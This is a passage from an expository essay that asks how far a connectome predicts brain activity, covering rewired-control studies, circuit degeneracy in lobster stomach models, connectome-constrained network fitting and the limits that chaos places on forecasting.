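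The theory also predicts only some things about the network. Someone who knows N and the number of stored patterns can predict how many errors to expect without knowing any connection strengths. They cannot predict which pattern a given cue will bring back, because the connection strengths determine that. Similarly, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas but not where a particular molecule is. Few people care about a particular molecule, but it often matters which name someone remembers.

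### Shuffling the wiring of a larval fly

Rewired controls, the shuffled copies mentioned with premise 2, let a researcher test which properties of a real brain average out. They are usually made by picking two connections at random, say from A to B and from C to D, and swapping their targets so that they run from A to D and from C to B. Each swap changes which neurons are connected but not how many connections each neuron sends and receives. After many swaps, the copy shares only those chosen statistics with the original. If it still behaves like the original, those statistics were enough to predict the behaviour; otherwise, the exact wiring matters.

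Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, modeled the brain of a fruit-fly larva from its connectome. The connectome has 3,013 neurons, and Therianos used the 2,825 that form a recurrent core, in which a signal can travel from any neuron to any other. Each neuron's activity is a number. At each step, the neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by how many synapses carry them, and passes the sum through a function that levels off at high values. He scaled all the connections by one common factor so that activity would not grow without limit, and he adjusted nothing for individual neurons. He then compared the network with 1,000 rewired copies that kept the number of connections into and out of every neuron and the total strength of its outgoing connections.

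| Property | Real wiring | Rewired copies (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest amplification in one step, relative to long-run amplification | 1.325 | 1.309 |
| Independent directions of activity, with input to every neuron | 2,426 | within 1% of the real value |
| Independent directions of activity, with eight input signals | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Share of neurons that become active when input arrives by its natural entry points | 20% | 67% |
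| Share of the four leading modes that falls on the mushroom body | 44% | 21% |

The shuffling preserved the first two properties, overall gain (how strongly the network amplifies activity) and dimensionality (how many patterns of activity can vary independently). A random network with the same number of neurons and connections, but without the other matched statistics, had a gain of 2.079 and a dimensionality of 1,503, so both properties do depend on the wiring, but through statistics that the shuffled copies share. The gain result is partly a consequence of the method, because the shuffling kept each neuron's total outgoing strength, which limits how much the gain can change. When only eight signals entered the network, the real wiring preserved more dimensions than the shuffled copies did.

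Rewiring changed the path that input takes through the brain. Therianos fed random signals in through the 80 neurons that send connections into the core and receive none back. In the real wiring, the activity stayed mostly in the pathway that handles smell, and none of the neurons in the central complex, the fly's navigation centre, became active. In a typical rewired copy, 77% of those neurons did. None of the 1,000 copies confined the activity as tightly as the real wiring.

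Some of this confinement comes from which types of neuron connect with which. Therianos made another 1,000 copies that also kept the number of connections between each pair of cell types, but not the individual partners. In these, the input reached 39% of the core, which is closer to the real 20% but still almost twice as much. The biggest remaining difference was in the Kenyon cells, which store associations in the mushroom body, the insect's learning centre. In the copies, 95% of them would become active, compared with 6.5% in the real wiring.

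The mushroom body also had an unusually large influence on the network's leading modes. A mode is a pattern of activity across all the neurons that keeps its shape from one step to the next as it grows or fades, and the leading modes are the ones that last longest. Activity in some neurons does more to start a mode than activity in others. For the four leading modes, the mushroom body held 44% of this influence, while the highest share in any of the 1,000 copies was 32%. Therianos cautions that this is a mathematical property of the connections and does not show that the mushroom body controls the rest of the brain.

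He also withdrew two findings after further checks. One involved the mushroom body's input zone, which makes smells easier to tell apart by spreading signals from a few neurons over many. In its best run, the real wiring did this better than all 30 rewired versions, but averaged over three runs, it did no better than a typical rewired version. This well-known function therefore appears to depend on the fan-out of the connections and the cells' thresholds, and very little on exactly which cells they connect to.

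The study describes a simplified model, not a living larva. The model has no spikes, gap junctions or neuromodulators, and all its synapses are excitatory, although the confinement persisted when Therianos randomly made synapses excitatory or inhibitory. His main set of copies didn't preserve the total strength of each neuron's incoming connections. Restoring it recovered about 37% of the confinement, but the activity went to mostly different neurons.

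### When a rewired control misleads

Whether a brain's real wiring appears to outperform random wiring can depend on how the comparison is set up. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect which way an edge was moving. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with random wiring. But both networks had started from settings that earlier training had fitted to the real wiring, and the advantage disappeared when both started from the same random settings. The real network also seemed to need less activity, but this difference disappeared when it was compared with shuffled copies in which each neuron kept its number of connections. Dhiman ran at most ten training steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the networks could eventually learn.

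Shuffling can also change more than the researcher intends. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) studied maps of the human brain in which each point is a whole region rather than a neuron. They used each map as a fixed network and trained only the part that reads out its activity. Earlier studies had found that such networks perform better than rewired copies, but rewiring changes both which regions connect and which connections are strong. In 200 adult brains, the placement of strong connections accounted for between 28% and 75% of the advantage, depending on the kind of copy. In 524 newborns, the advantage of the wiring itself was larger. But an artificial network with connections mostly between neighbours and a few long-range ones did as well or better. Outperforming a shuffled copy therefore doesn't show that only a brain's wiring can perform that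 well.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compares circuits in the adult fly brain by modelling them under hundreds of different assumptions about the cells' properties. One circuit keeps track of the direction the fly is facing. Its neurons form a ring, and a patch of activity on the ring marks the direction, even in the dark. The patch persisted under 42% of the 400 sets of assumptions with the real wiring, and under none when the whole circuit was rewired. When Liu gave each wiring the assumptions that suited it best, the real circuit scored 0.88 for memory and the fully rewired ones scored below 0.29. An average cannot replace this wiring, because the patch depends on the ring.

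In the mushroom body, Liu's results depended on which connections he shuffled. Shuffling the inputs to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference under 99% of the assumptions. Mixing up the dopamine signals for reward and punishment made the model worse at remembering which smells were good. For the connections that leave the Kenyon cells, the effect of shuffling depended on which type of Kenyon cell was most active, which a wiring diagram does not show. The real wiring did better than the shuffled wiring when Liu chose assumptions that made the real network learn, but worse when he chose assumptions that fitted independent evidence about the cells. At the activity levels that imaging implies, the model with the real wiring hardly learned at all. It is more likely that the model is missing something than that the fly is badly wired.

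### Size or specificity

These results show that some properties of a nervous system average out, including the larval network's overall gain and how the mushroom body spreads out smells. These could be predicted from the neurons and a few statistics about how they connect. Other properties, such as where input goes or whether a fly can keep track of its heading, depend on which neuron connects to which, so they would not average out however many neurons there were.

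So premise 2 depends mainly on specificity. Predicting what a heading circuit of 155 neurons does requires its exact wiring, while predicting how a gas of 10^22 molecules behaves requires only a few totals. In a 2014 article on the connectome, whose closing paragraphs Bownds reproduces, the physicist Robert Laughlin compares mapping a brain's connections to mapping roads in the hope of understanding an economy. He also traces the difficulty to something other than size, but he attributes it to a stage of organisation that is unstable like the weather, which raises the separate issue of chaos.

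Premise 2 is therefore a good argument against predicting what a brain does from isolated neurons, even with statistics about typical connections added, but it gives no reason to think that prediction fails once the connections are known. Therianos calculated where input would go in his model directly from the synapse counts, and other researchers have simulated the whole brain of an adult fly, which has about fifty times as many neurons. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain, and the brain's size makes doing so very expensive.

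## What a wiring diagram leaves open

According to premise 3, someone with grade 2 knowledge, who knows both the wiring and the isolated cells, still can't predict what activity will run through the wiring. Real connectomes provide less than grade 2 knowledge, so a failed prediction from a connectome supports premise 3 only if it would still have failed with better knowledge of the isolated cells.

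### Two synapses out of 58

The worm *C. elegans* backs away when touched lightly on the head and speeds forward when touched on the tail. Martin Chalfie worked out the circuits for both responses in the 1980s, as Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes. He used the wiring diagram and earlier findings to predict which neurons carried the signal, then killed those neurons with a laser to see whether the response disappeared.

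The touch sensors in the worm's tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the response, and the sensors reach it through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, the essential link is 2 of the sensors' 58 synapses, both of them gap junctions. Ranking the pathways by number of synapses would have given no reason to single out the essential one. Biologists' early guesses about how signals flow through the worm's wiring were largely wrong.

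This shows that the number of synapses in a connection is a poor guide to how much the connection matters. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because people made the guesses by inspecting a diagram. A simulation with the right cell properties might have picked out the gap junctions, and grade 2 knowledge includes which synapses are gap junctions. The laser experiments also tested only one kind of behaviour, so the other 56 synapses may do something else.

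### One diagram, opposite behaviours

The worm's ADL pair of sensory neurons detects a pheromone, a chemical signal that other worms release. ADL's chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone. Its gap junctions connect to a hub neuron, RMG, which promotes gathering with other worms. The worm can respond to the same chemical in opposite ways, depending on which set of connections has more influence. Neuropeptide signalling through a receptor called NPR-1 can silence the hub's circuit while leaving ADL's chemical synapses working.

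In this case, even a wiring diagram that was correct in every detail might not settle whether the worm approaches or retreats. Some of the missing knowledge is grade 1, because a complete record of the isolated hub neuron would include its response to the neuropeptide. But it takes grade 3 knowledge to tell whether the neuropeptide is acting on the hub at that moment.

Biologists have studied this kind of switching most closely in the ganglion that controls a crab's stomach, which has fewer than 30 neurons and produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm filters food and runs continuously, at about one cycle a second. The gastric mill rhythm, which drives the teeth inside the stomach, is about ten times slower and comes and goes. Many of the ganglion's neurons can fire in time with either rhythm, depending on the neuromodulators around them, so drawing it as two circuits is a convenient simplification.

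Every neuron and synapse in this ganglion responds to at least one neuromodulator. Some synapses visible under a microscope have no detectable effect until a neuromodulator strengthens them. Neuromodulators can also change the cells, for example by making a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Some neuromodulators arrive through the circulation, and an electron microscope cannot show which cells they reach.

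The vertebrate eye has the same flexibility. Around dawn, certain cells in the retina release dopamine, which closes some of the gap junctions that carry signals from the rods, the receptors for dim light. This adapts the retina to daylight, yet a diagram of its cells and contacts could be the same at midnight and at noon.

### When the wiring is enough

The effects of wiring, cells and synaptic strengths are easier to separate in a computer model than in an animal. Gutierrez and Marder (2014), in *Modulation of a Single Neuron Has State-Dependent Actions on Circuit Dynamics*, simulated five neurons loosely based on the crab's ganglion. Two form a fast half-centre oscillator, in which each neuron inhibits the other, and two form a slow one. The fifth, the hub, has an electrical synapse with one neuron in each pair and is inhibited by the other neuron. On its own, the hub oscillates at a speed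 between those of the two pairs.

In earlier work with Timothy O'Leary, they had found three ways to switch the hub between the fast and slow rhythms: changing the strength of the electrical synapses, of the inhibition onto the hub, or of the inhibition within the two pairs. None of these adds or removes a connection. Seeing the hub switch is not enough to tell which of the three changed.

For the 2014 study, Gutierrez and Marder created 143 versions of the hub neuron. All oscillated at almost exactly 0.57 cycles a second when isolated, but they had very different membrane currents. Gutierrez and Marder put each version into the circuit twice. With strong inhibition onto the hub and weak electrical synapses, nearly all 143 joined the slow rhythm. With the two strengths swapped, some hubs joined the slow rhythm and others the fast one, a few brought all five neurons to the same speed, and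 some produced patterns too irregular to classify.

This is good evidence for premise 3, at least in a model. The same five cells and connections could produce different patterns when only the synaptic strengths changed, so complete grade 2 knowledge would not have been enough to predict the pattern. But in the first setting, someone who knew the wiring and the synaptic strengths could have predicted it while knowing almost nothing about the hub's currents. Gutierrez and Marder conclude that whether a connectome is sufficient depends on the neuromodulators, because they can move a circuit from one setting to the other.

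### Twenty million stomach circuits

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied how precisely a circuit's cells and synapses must be tuned for it to work. They chose the pyloric rhythm of the lobster, whose stomach ganglion is much like the crab's. In this rhythm, neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, starting with the pacemaker group, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY.

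They represented each group with one model neuron and joined the three with seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the strengths of eight membrane currents and all behaved plausibly in isolation. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could have any of six. The number of possible circuits was therefore

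$$5\times 5\times 6\times 5^4\times 6^3 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

They simulated all of them, which took a cluster of computers several months.

In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%, the neurons burst in the right order. The team compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as cycle length and the duration of each neuron's burst. Of these, 452,516, or 2.2% of all the circuits, fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15. In the circuits that failed, some neurons were silent or fired without pause, some burst irregularly, and some burst in the wrong order.

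Circuits with the same synaptic strengths could behave very differently if their cells differed. In one circuit, LP fired steadily while the other two neurons were silent. In another, PY burst only on every second cycle, and a third produced a proper rhythm. The missing knowledge here is about the cells, so it belongs to grade 1. Other circuits had the same cells and differed only in synaptic strength, and they also ranged from failure to a proper rhythm. This supports premise 3 more directly.

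The team's main finding was that very different circuits can produce almost the same rhythm. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among the 452,516 successful circuits, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in the living animal. To see whether a stricter test would narrow the range, the team picked one successful circuit and looked for others within 10% of it on all 15 measures. They found 633, and most synapses still varied over the whole range.

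This is degeneracy, in which different combinations of properties produce the same function. (Philosophers make a similar claim about mental states, which they call multiple realisability.) Degeneracy makes a circuit's behaviour easier to predict in one respect. If a synapse can be three times stronger without disturbing the rhythm, nobody needs to measure it precisely. But about 98% of the combinations failed, so a change in one property has to go with suitable values of the others.

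Filling gaps in a connectome with averages is risky because different combinations of properties can produce the same healthy response. Suppose a neuron's response equals the strength of a synapse multiplied by the excitability of the cell, and a response of 4 is healthy. One animal has a strength of 1 and an excitability of 4, and another has a strength of 4 and an excitability of 1, so both are healthy. A modeller who averages the two animals gets 2.5 for each property and a response of 6.25, which neither animal has.

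The percentages depend on which synapse strengths the team chose to test. The tested circuits also had different wiring diagrams, because a synapse with a strength of zero is a missing synapse, and only 4.8 million of the 20.25 million circuits had all seven. The 20% is therefore not the chance that one fixed wiring diagram will produce the right order.

### Do real animals vary this much?

The simulations show that lobsters could have widely different circuits that do the same job, but not whether they actually do. In *Models wagging the dog* (2007), Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to argue that this question was still open after the 2004 study. They questioned whether a large database of models is a suitable way to answer it, and in their summary they called the belief that it had been settled a dangerous misunderstanding.

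The 2004 team had noted that real circuits might vary less because a lobster's circuit has to work under many different neuromodulators. Some of the 452,516 successful circuits might fail once a neuromodulator changed their cells or synapses. Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Stability despite perturbation* (2020) reports simulations in which rhythmic circuits with different components can produce nearly identical output, and disturbing the circuits can reveal the difference. Predictions based on the wrong parameters might therefore be accurate until the animal's circumstances change.

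When physiologists measured individual membrane currents in the same identifiable neuron from different crustaceans, the currents varied several-fold. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* (2025) likewise treats substantial variation between animals, in both synaptic strength and cell properties, as an established difficulty in modelling circuits. These findings do not show that living animals fill the whole range in the simulations, but they do mean that predicting what a particular animal will do may require measurements from that animal.

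Degeneracy also appears in artificial networks that learn tasks resembling cognition. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including comparing two pulses separated by a delay and tracking position from speed and direction. When the researchers made a task harder, independently trained networks became more alike in how their activity changed over time but less alike in their connection strengths. So we may be able to infer more about a network's activity than about its connections from the task it performs. Networks with more units were more alike in both activity and connection strengths, which gives some reason to doubt that degeneracy must increase with brain size.

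### Which missing facts matter most

A connectome leaves out many properties, so it would help to know which ones to measure first. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tests this in an updated version of the lobster model. The researchers built 100 circuits that had different parameters but all produced a normal pyloric rhythm. They then changed either all the membrane conductances or all the synaptic conductances by random amounts, up to a chosen percentage, and checked whether the rhythm survived. In all 100 circuits, the rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the membrane conductances than in the synaptic ones.

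This may be partly because each circuit has 27 membrane conductances and only 7 synapses, so changing the membrane conductances gives more chances to disrupt the rhythm. But when the researchers varied just two conductances at a time in two of the circuits, the rhythm still tolerated more change in the synapses. They warn that all the synapses in this ganglion are inhibitory. Increasing inhibition has less and less effect once a cell's voltage is near the lowest level the synapse can produce, while an excitatory synapse can set off further currents in the receiving cell. A part of the brain with many excitatory synapses might therefore give the opposite result.

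If the result does hold more widely, it counts against predictions from a connectome alone, because a connectome records synapses but very little about membrane currents. It does little to support premise 3, because membrane currents are properties of single cells, and an ideal predictor with grade 2 knowledge already knows them.

### Recording a few neurons

A researcher can record some of the neurons at work and use the wiring to infer the rest, instead of measuring every missing property. The two mutually inhibiting units described earlier show how. Each had a threshold of 1 and an input of 1, which fell to 0 when the other was active.

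Suppose we know the wiring, but each unit's threshold could be 0, 1 or 2. If both thresholds are 0, both units are active at every tick after the start, and the pair has no memory. If both are 2, neither unit is active at any tick after the start. The pair has a memory only when both thresholds are 1, so we cannot tell from the wiring whether it has one.

| | Unit 2's threshold is 0 | Unit 2's threshold is 1 | Unit 2's threshold is 2 |
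|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1's threshold is 0 | always active | always active | always active |
| Unit 1's threshold is 1 | active once, then silent | alternates | always active |
| Unit 1's threshold is 2 | never active | never active | never active |

If we record only unit 1 and it alternates, both thresholds must be 1. If it is active once and then falls silent, unit 2 must have a threshold of 0 and be active at every tick. In both cases we know what unit 2 is doing without recording it. But if unit 1 is always active or never active, we can't tell from the recording what unit 2 is doing, so it can matter which neuron someone records.

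The inference depends on knowing the wiring. A unit that inhibited itself would also alternate, so unless we could rule that out, we could infer nothing about unit 2 from unit 1's record.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in much larger networks. One simulated network, the teacher, stands for a brain with a mapped connectome. A second network, the student, has the same wiring but different single-neuron parameters, such as gain, which sets how strongly a neuron responds to a change in input, and bias, which works like a threshold. The researchers adjusted the student's parameters until it reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also reproduced the activity of the others.

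*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task. Students with the same wiring as the teacher could behave differently from it, for the same reason that the two units could be a memory or a pair that is always active. Recording a small number of neurons could remove this ambiguity. The team applied the method to networks built on two fly connectomes, the circuit that controls movement in the larva and the one that tracks heading in the adult. They could generally infer the activity of unrecorded neurons much better than chance, but the inference failed without the connectome.

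The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. For example, if a thousand neurons all follow combinations of the same three patterns, a handful of well-chosen recordings can track all three. The theory can also be used to estimate which neurons would be most useful to record next. If brains have low-dimensional activity, the gap described in premise 3 might take far fewer recordings to close than the number of unmeasured parameters suggests.

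But the simulations make the problem easier than it would be in an animal. Both networks follow the same kind of equations, and the student's wiring is exactly right. A real connectome contains errors and unassigned synapses, and real neurons may not follow the modeller's equations. The parameters may also change. If a neuromodulator changes the cells' gains when the animal is hungry, recordings from a well-fed animal might lead to wrong predictions about a hungry one.

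### A good fit with the wrong mechanism

Researchers often record a small fraction of a circuit's neurons without knowing the wiring, train a recurrent network to reproduce the recordings, and study the trained network to learn how the circuit works. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024) that the trained network can work differently from the circuit even when it fits the recordings very well.

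They simulated two circuits that both keep a running total of an input, as an animal might when it weighs evidence before deciding. In both, the neurons' activity z follows the equation

$$\tau\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Jz + bu$$

Here u is the input, b sets how it reaches each neuron, and J contains the strengths of the connections. The term −z makes activity fade, while Jz lets the neurons sustain one another's activity. If a pattern of activity feeds back to itself with strength λ, it fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). If τ is 20 milliseconds, a pattern with no feedback fades in about 20 milliseconds, and one with λ = 0.99 lasts about 2 seconds.

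One of the circuits was a line attractor, which has a single pattern with λ at exactly 1. That pattern never fades, so its level can store the total. The other was a feedforward chain, in which no pattern sustains itself. Each pattern passes the signal to the next, and the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end of the chain. Each pattern can involve many neurons, so recordings of single cells may not reveal the chain.

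The team recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a model with five internal dimensions to each set of recordings. The models matched the recordings very well, but they represented both circuits as line attractors. Earlier studies had scored models by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their two longest time constants, and had treated a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, although the chain itself had no such pattern.

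The cause is probably that the fitted model is small. It has too few dimensions to form a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only with a pattern that sustains itself. A shorter account of the work, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, explains when this error occurs. If the real network is linear with symmetric connections and the recording is long enough, the fitted model cannot show persistence that the real network lacks. Without this symmetry, the fitted model can be badly wrong. In a nonlinear example, it settled into a repeating cycle that the original network did not have.

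Other researchers have used fitted models of this kind to argue that line attractors underlie aggression and mating. Qian's team did not show that those conclusions are false, but the fits alone are weaker evidence than they seemed. The team recommends testing such claims by directly changing the neurons' activity.

Models that fit ordinary brain activity can also fail to predict what happens when someone interferes with it. Optogenetics uses light to switch chosen types of neuron on or off. According to *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, standard recurrent networks predicted its effects poorly, even when they fit undisturbed activity best. Networks built with information about how the different types of neuron connect did better.

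These results are compatible with those of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, because Qian's models were fitted without wiring data. Knowing which connections exist can prevent this kind of error, even when their strengths are unknown. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish, where the researchers knew the true circuit. A model without wiring data largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another and made up for it with false feedback inside the second group. When the researchers specified which neurons in the first group could contact which neurons in the second, but not how strongly, the model recovered the signs of the connections and their pattern of strengths.

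### "Necessary, but not sufficient"

Around 2012 the neuroscientists Anthony Movshon and Sebastian Seung debated at Columbia University whether mapping connectomes was worth the cost. Seung was the best-known advocate of mapping the human brain. Movshon said that the worm's connectome, which biologists had known for more than twenty years, "by itself has not explained anything". Biologists still had no comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

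Biologists who worked on the worm disagreed about how much this mattered. Cornelia Bargmann told Scientific American that the connectome had helped researchers learn much of what they knew about the worm's rapid behaviours, because they used it to form hypotheses before each experiment. Chalfie said that without it his team would not have known which cells connected to which. Oliver Hobert compared the connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving. Many people in the field called a connectome necessary but not sufficient.

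Movshon's and Chalfie's claims don't conflict much, because Movshon was talking about what the diagram explains alone, while Chalfie used it together with a laser and earlier findings. There was more disagreement about money. Bargmann defended the worm's connectome but opposed a "Manhattan Project" for larger ones because she thought scientists were not yet good enough at reading them.

The strongest argument that a connectome is necessary is that it can rule out direct connections between neurons, which studies of isolated cells cannot do. The worm's roughly 5,000 chemical synapses can link at most 5,000 of its 90,902 ordered pairs of neurons, and its 600 gap junctions, which work in both directions, can link at most another 1,200. The diagram therefore rules out a direct synaptic connection for at least 93% of the pairs, although neuropeptides can carry signals between neurons that share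 no synapse.

A circuit can produce a normal rhythm without having every connection right. Some of the model lobster circuits that did so lacked synapses that the animal has. The 2004 team suggested that apparently redundant synapses might still keep the rhythm steady if the cells were less regular than those in the model.

A connectome rules out more possibilities when neurons connect sparsely. If every neuron contacted every other, a list of who contacts whom would rule out nothing, and everything would depend on the strengths of the connections. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a connectome to generate detailed hypotheses about how circuits work, and found that this is more likely to succeed when neurons connect sparsely. Anatomists have found sparse connections in every species and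 brain region they have examined.

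## How far small differences limit prediction

Suppose a laboratory knew a brain's cells, its wiring, the strength of every synapse and almost the exact voltage of every membrane, which is close to grade 3 knowledge. According to premise 4, the laboratory's forecast would still go wrong, because a small error in the starting state can grow into a large one.

### Unpredictable behaviour from fixed rules

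One simple rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.6 becomes 1.2 and then 0.2. The rule involves no randomness, but starting from 0.137 gives 0.144 after nine steps, while starting from 0.138 gives 0.656. The gap doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.512, so someone who knew the starting number only to the nearest hundredth could predict almost nothing about the ninth result. Mathematicians call a system chaotic if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds but magnifies tiny differences exponentially.

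Brains may be chaotic too. Neurons removed from the brain and given a constant current respond in an orderly way that simple models can predict (Kadmon, 2024, *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks*). But in a working network, neurons fire irregularly and respond differently to the same stimulus each time. *Chaos in random neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, 1988) showed that irregular wiring could be enough to cause this, even if no neuron behaves randomly.

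Their model has N units. The input to unit i, written h, changes according to

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\tanh(g\,h_j)$$

The term −h makes a unit's activity decay when it has no input from the others, and time is measured relative to how long that decay takes. The sum is the input from the other units. Each unit's output is an S-shaped function of its own input, and the gain g sets how steep that function is. J with two subscripts is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. Each strength is drawn at random from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of J/√N, then stays fixed. The strength of the connection from A to B is therefore unrelated to the strength of the one from B to A. In Hopfield's memory network the two were equal, which guaranteed that the network would settle.

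Sompolinsky's team used mean-field theory to show that, when N is very large, all activity dies away if gJ is below 1 and is chaotic if gJ is above 1. When activity is weak, the S-shaped function is almost a straight line with slope g, so the pattern of activity that sustains itself best feeds back to itself with a strength of about gJ. If gJ is below 1, even this pattern fades, but if it is above 1, many patterns grow at once until the units approach their maximum output. These patterns disturb one another, so the network never settles.

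This threshold applies only to the model, which has no spikes and no outside input. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that theorists later found a similar transition in networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, if the synapses act slowly compared with the typical interval between spikes. Outside input can also suppress chaos. According to Kadmon, a steady input to all the units raises the threshold, and a rhythmic input can make the activity follow its rhythm. So we cannot tell from the connection strengths alone whether a real brain is chaotic.

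### What better measurements buy

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which two almost identical states of a system move apart. (It is unrelated to the feedback strength λ in the line-attractor model.) If a forecast starts with an error δ, the error after a time t is about δ multiplied by e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error we can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon T:

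$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

The important feature is the logarithm. Suppose 1/λ is 100 milliseconds and we can tolerate an error of 1 millivolt in each neuron's voltage.

| Starting error (millivolts) | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 0.92 seconds |
| 0.0000001 | 1.61 seconds |

The starting error in each row is a thousand times smaller than in the row before, which extends the forecast by only about 0.7 seconds. Probably no instrument could reach the precision in the last row, because a single ion crossing the membrane of a cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads changes the cell's voltage by about 0.0000016 millivolts. A one-minute forecast would need a starting error below 10^−260 millivolts.

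If the system follows fixed rules, this limits prediction only in practice, because an ideal predictor has no starting error.

The formula also applies only to very small errors. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) describes a model network of inhibitory neurons in which tiny disturbances die out, but a single added spike makes the activity diverge exponentially. Each possible course of the network's activity is surrounded by a narrow tube. An error that stays inside the tube dies out, while a larger one moves the network into a neighbouring tube, where its activity takes a different course. A precise enough measurement would therefore give an accurate forecast for as long as nothing disturbed the network, but one unexpected spike could make the forecast wrong.

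How fast errors grow can also depend on the details of single cells. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) simulated networks and varied how abruptly each neuron's spikes began. As the spikes became more abrupt, the fastest-growing errors at first grew faster, then more slowly, and in some networks the chaos disappeared. The neurons' firing rates and the irregularity of their spikes hardly changed, so we cannot tell from these common measurements whether a network is chaotic. Engelken's team thinks that spikes in real cortical neurons begin abruptly enough to produce long, nearly stable periods with short bursts of intense chaos. If so, some moments would be much easier to forecast from than others.

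### One extra spike in a rat's brain

Researchers cannot return a living brain to an earlier state and run it again with one spike added, so London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated the effect of an extra spike. They multiplied the number of neurons that a cortical neuron connects to, which earlier anatomical work had put at about 1,500, by the probability that a single input makes the receiving neuron fire a spike it would not otherwise have fired.

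To measure this probability, the researchers recorded from 40 neurons in anaesthetised rats, in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They injected tiny pulses of current, shaped like those a synapse produces, and compared how often each neuron fired in the next 5 milliseconds with its average rate. The effect was clear only over many trials. They calculated that a typical excitatory input adds an extra spike about 1.9% of the time. Across a neuron's 1,500 connections, one added spike would therefore cause about 28 more, with an uncertainty of 13 either way.

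If each of the 28 extra spikes caused another 28, there would be 17 million after five rounds. This doesn't happen, because some of the extra spikes come from inhibitory neurons and prevent other spikes. Eventually missing spikes become as common as extra ones, so the total stays roughly normal, but the pattern becomes quite different.

The 28 spikes were estimated rather than counted, so the team checked the figure in a second experiment. They made single neurons fire about 13,000 times in total and recorded the surrounding neurons with a 16-channel probe. If the estimate was right, each neighbour's firing rate should briefly rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes a second. The measured rise was 0.03 to 0.065, which is good support for the estimate because the two came from different kinds of measurement.

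The team concluded that the cortex probably doesn't rely on exact spike times for most of its work. They calculated that the amplified differences make a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts between trials, independently of the stimulus. To fire at a precise moment, a neuron would need a sudden rise in voltage much larger than this variation. In their recordings, rises that could time a spike to within a millisecond occurred about once every three hours per neuron. They think the cortex instead uses the average firing rate of large groups of neurons, which an extra spike barely alters.

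They cautioned that large, fast rises may be more common in awake animals and that dendrites might time spikes precisely without a large voltage change in the cell body. They also excluded the first wave of activity after a rapidly changing stimulus, where other researchers had found timing accurate to a millisecond.

### What later experiments changed

Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the same part of the cortex in awake mice as they moved their whiskers to touch things. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief windows just after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch varied much less than it would if firing were random. This fits the exception that London's team made, and shows that the exception covers some of what the barrel cortex does in ordinary life.

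A simulation suggests how chaos and precise timing can coexist. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The researchers saved the model's complete state and resumed from it twice, which nobody can do with an animal. When synapses released neurotransmitter at random, as real ones do, after 20 milliseconds the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. When the researchers removed the randomness and added one spike to one of the runs, the two still diverged, though more slowly.

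The researchers then gave the model the same input in every run, using spikes recorded from a rat's thalamus (which relays touch signals to the cortex) while its whiskers moved. Some neurons fired at almost the same millisecond every time. The connections within the cortex amplified noise, but they also made the response more reliable. Most neurons lost this precision when the researchers replaced input from their neighbours with a recording of spontaneous activity. A forecaster who knew the input could therefore predict the timing of some spikes quite accurately, even though the voltages kept diverging between runs.

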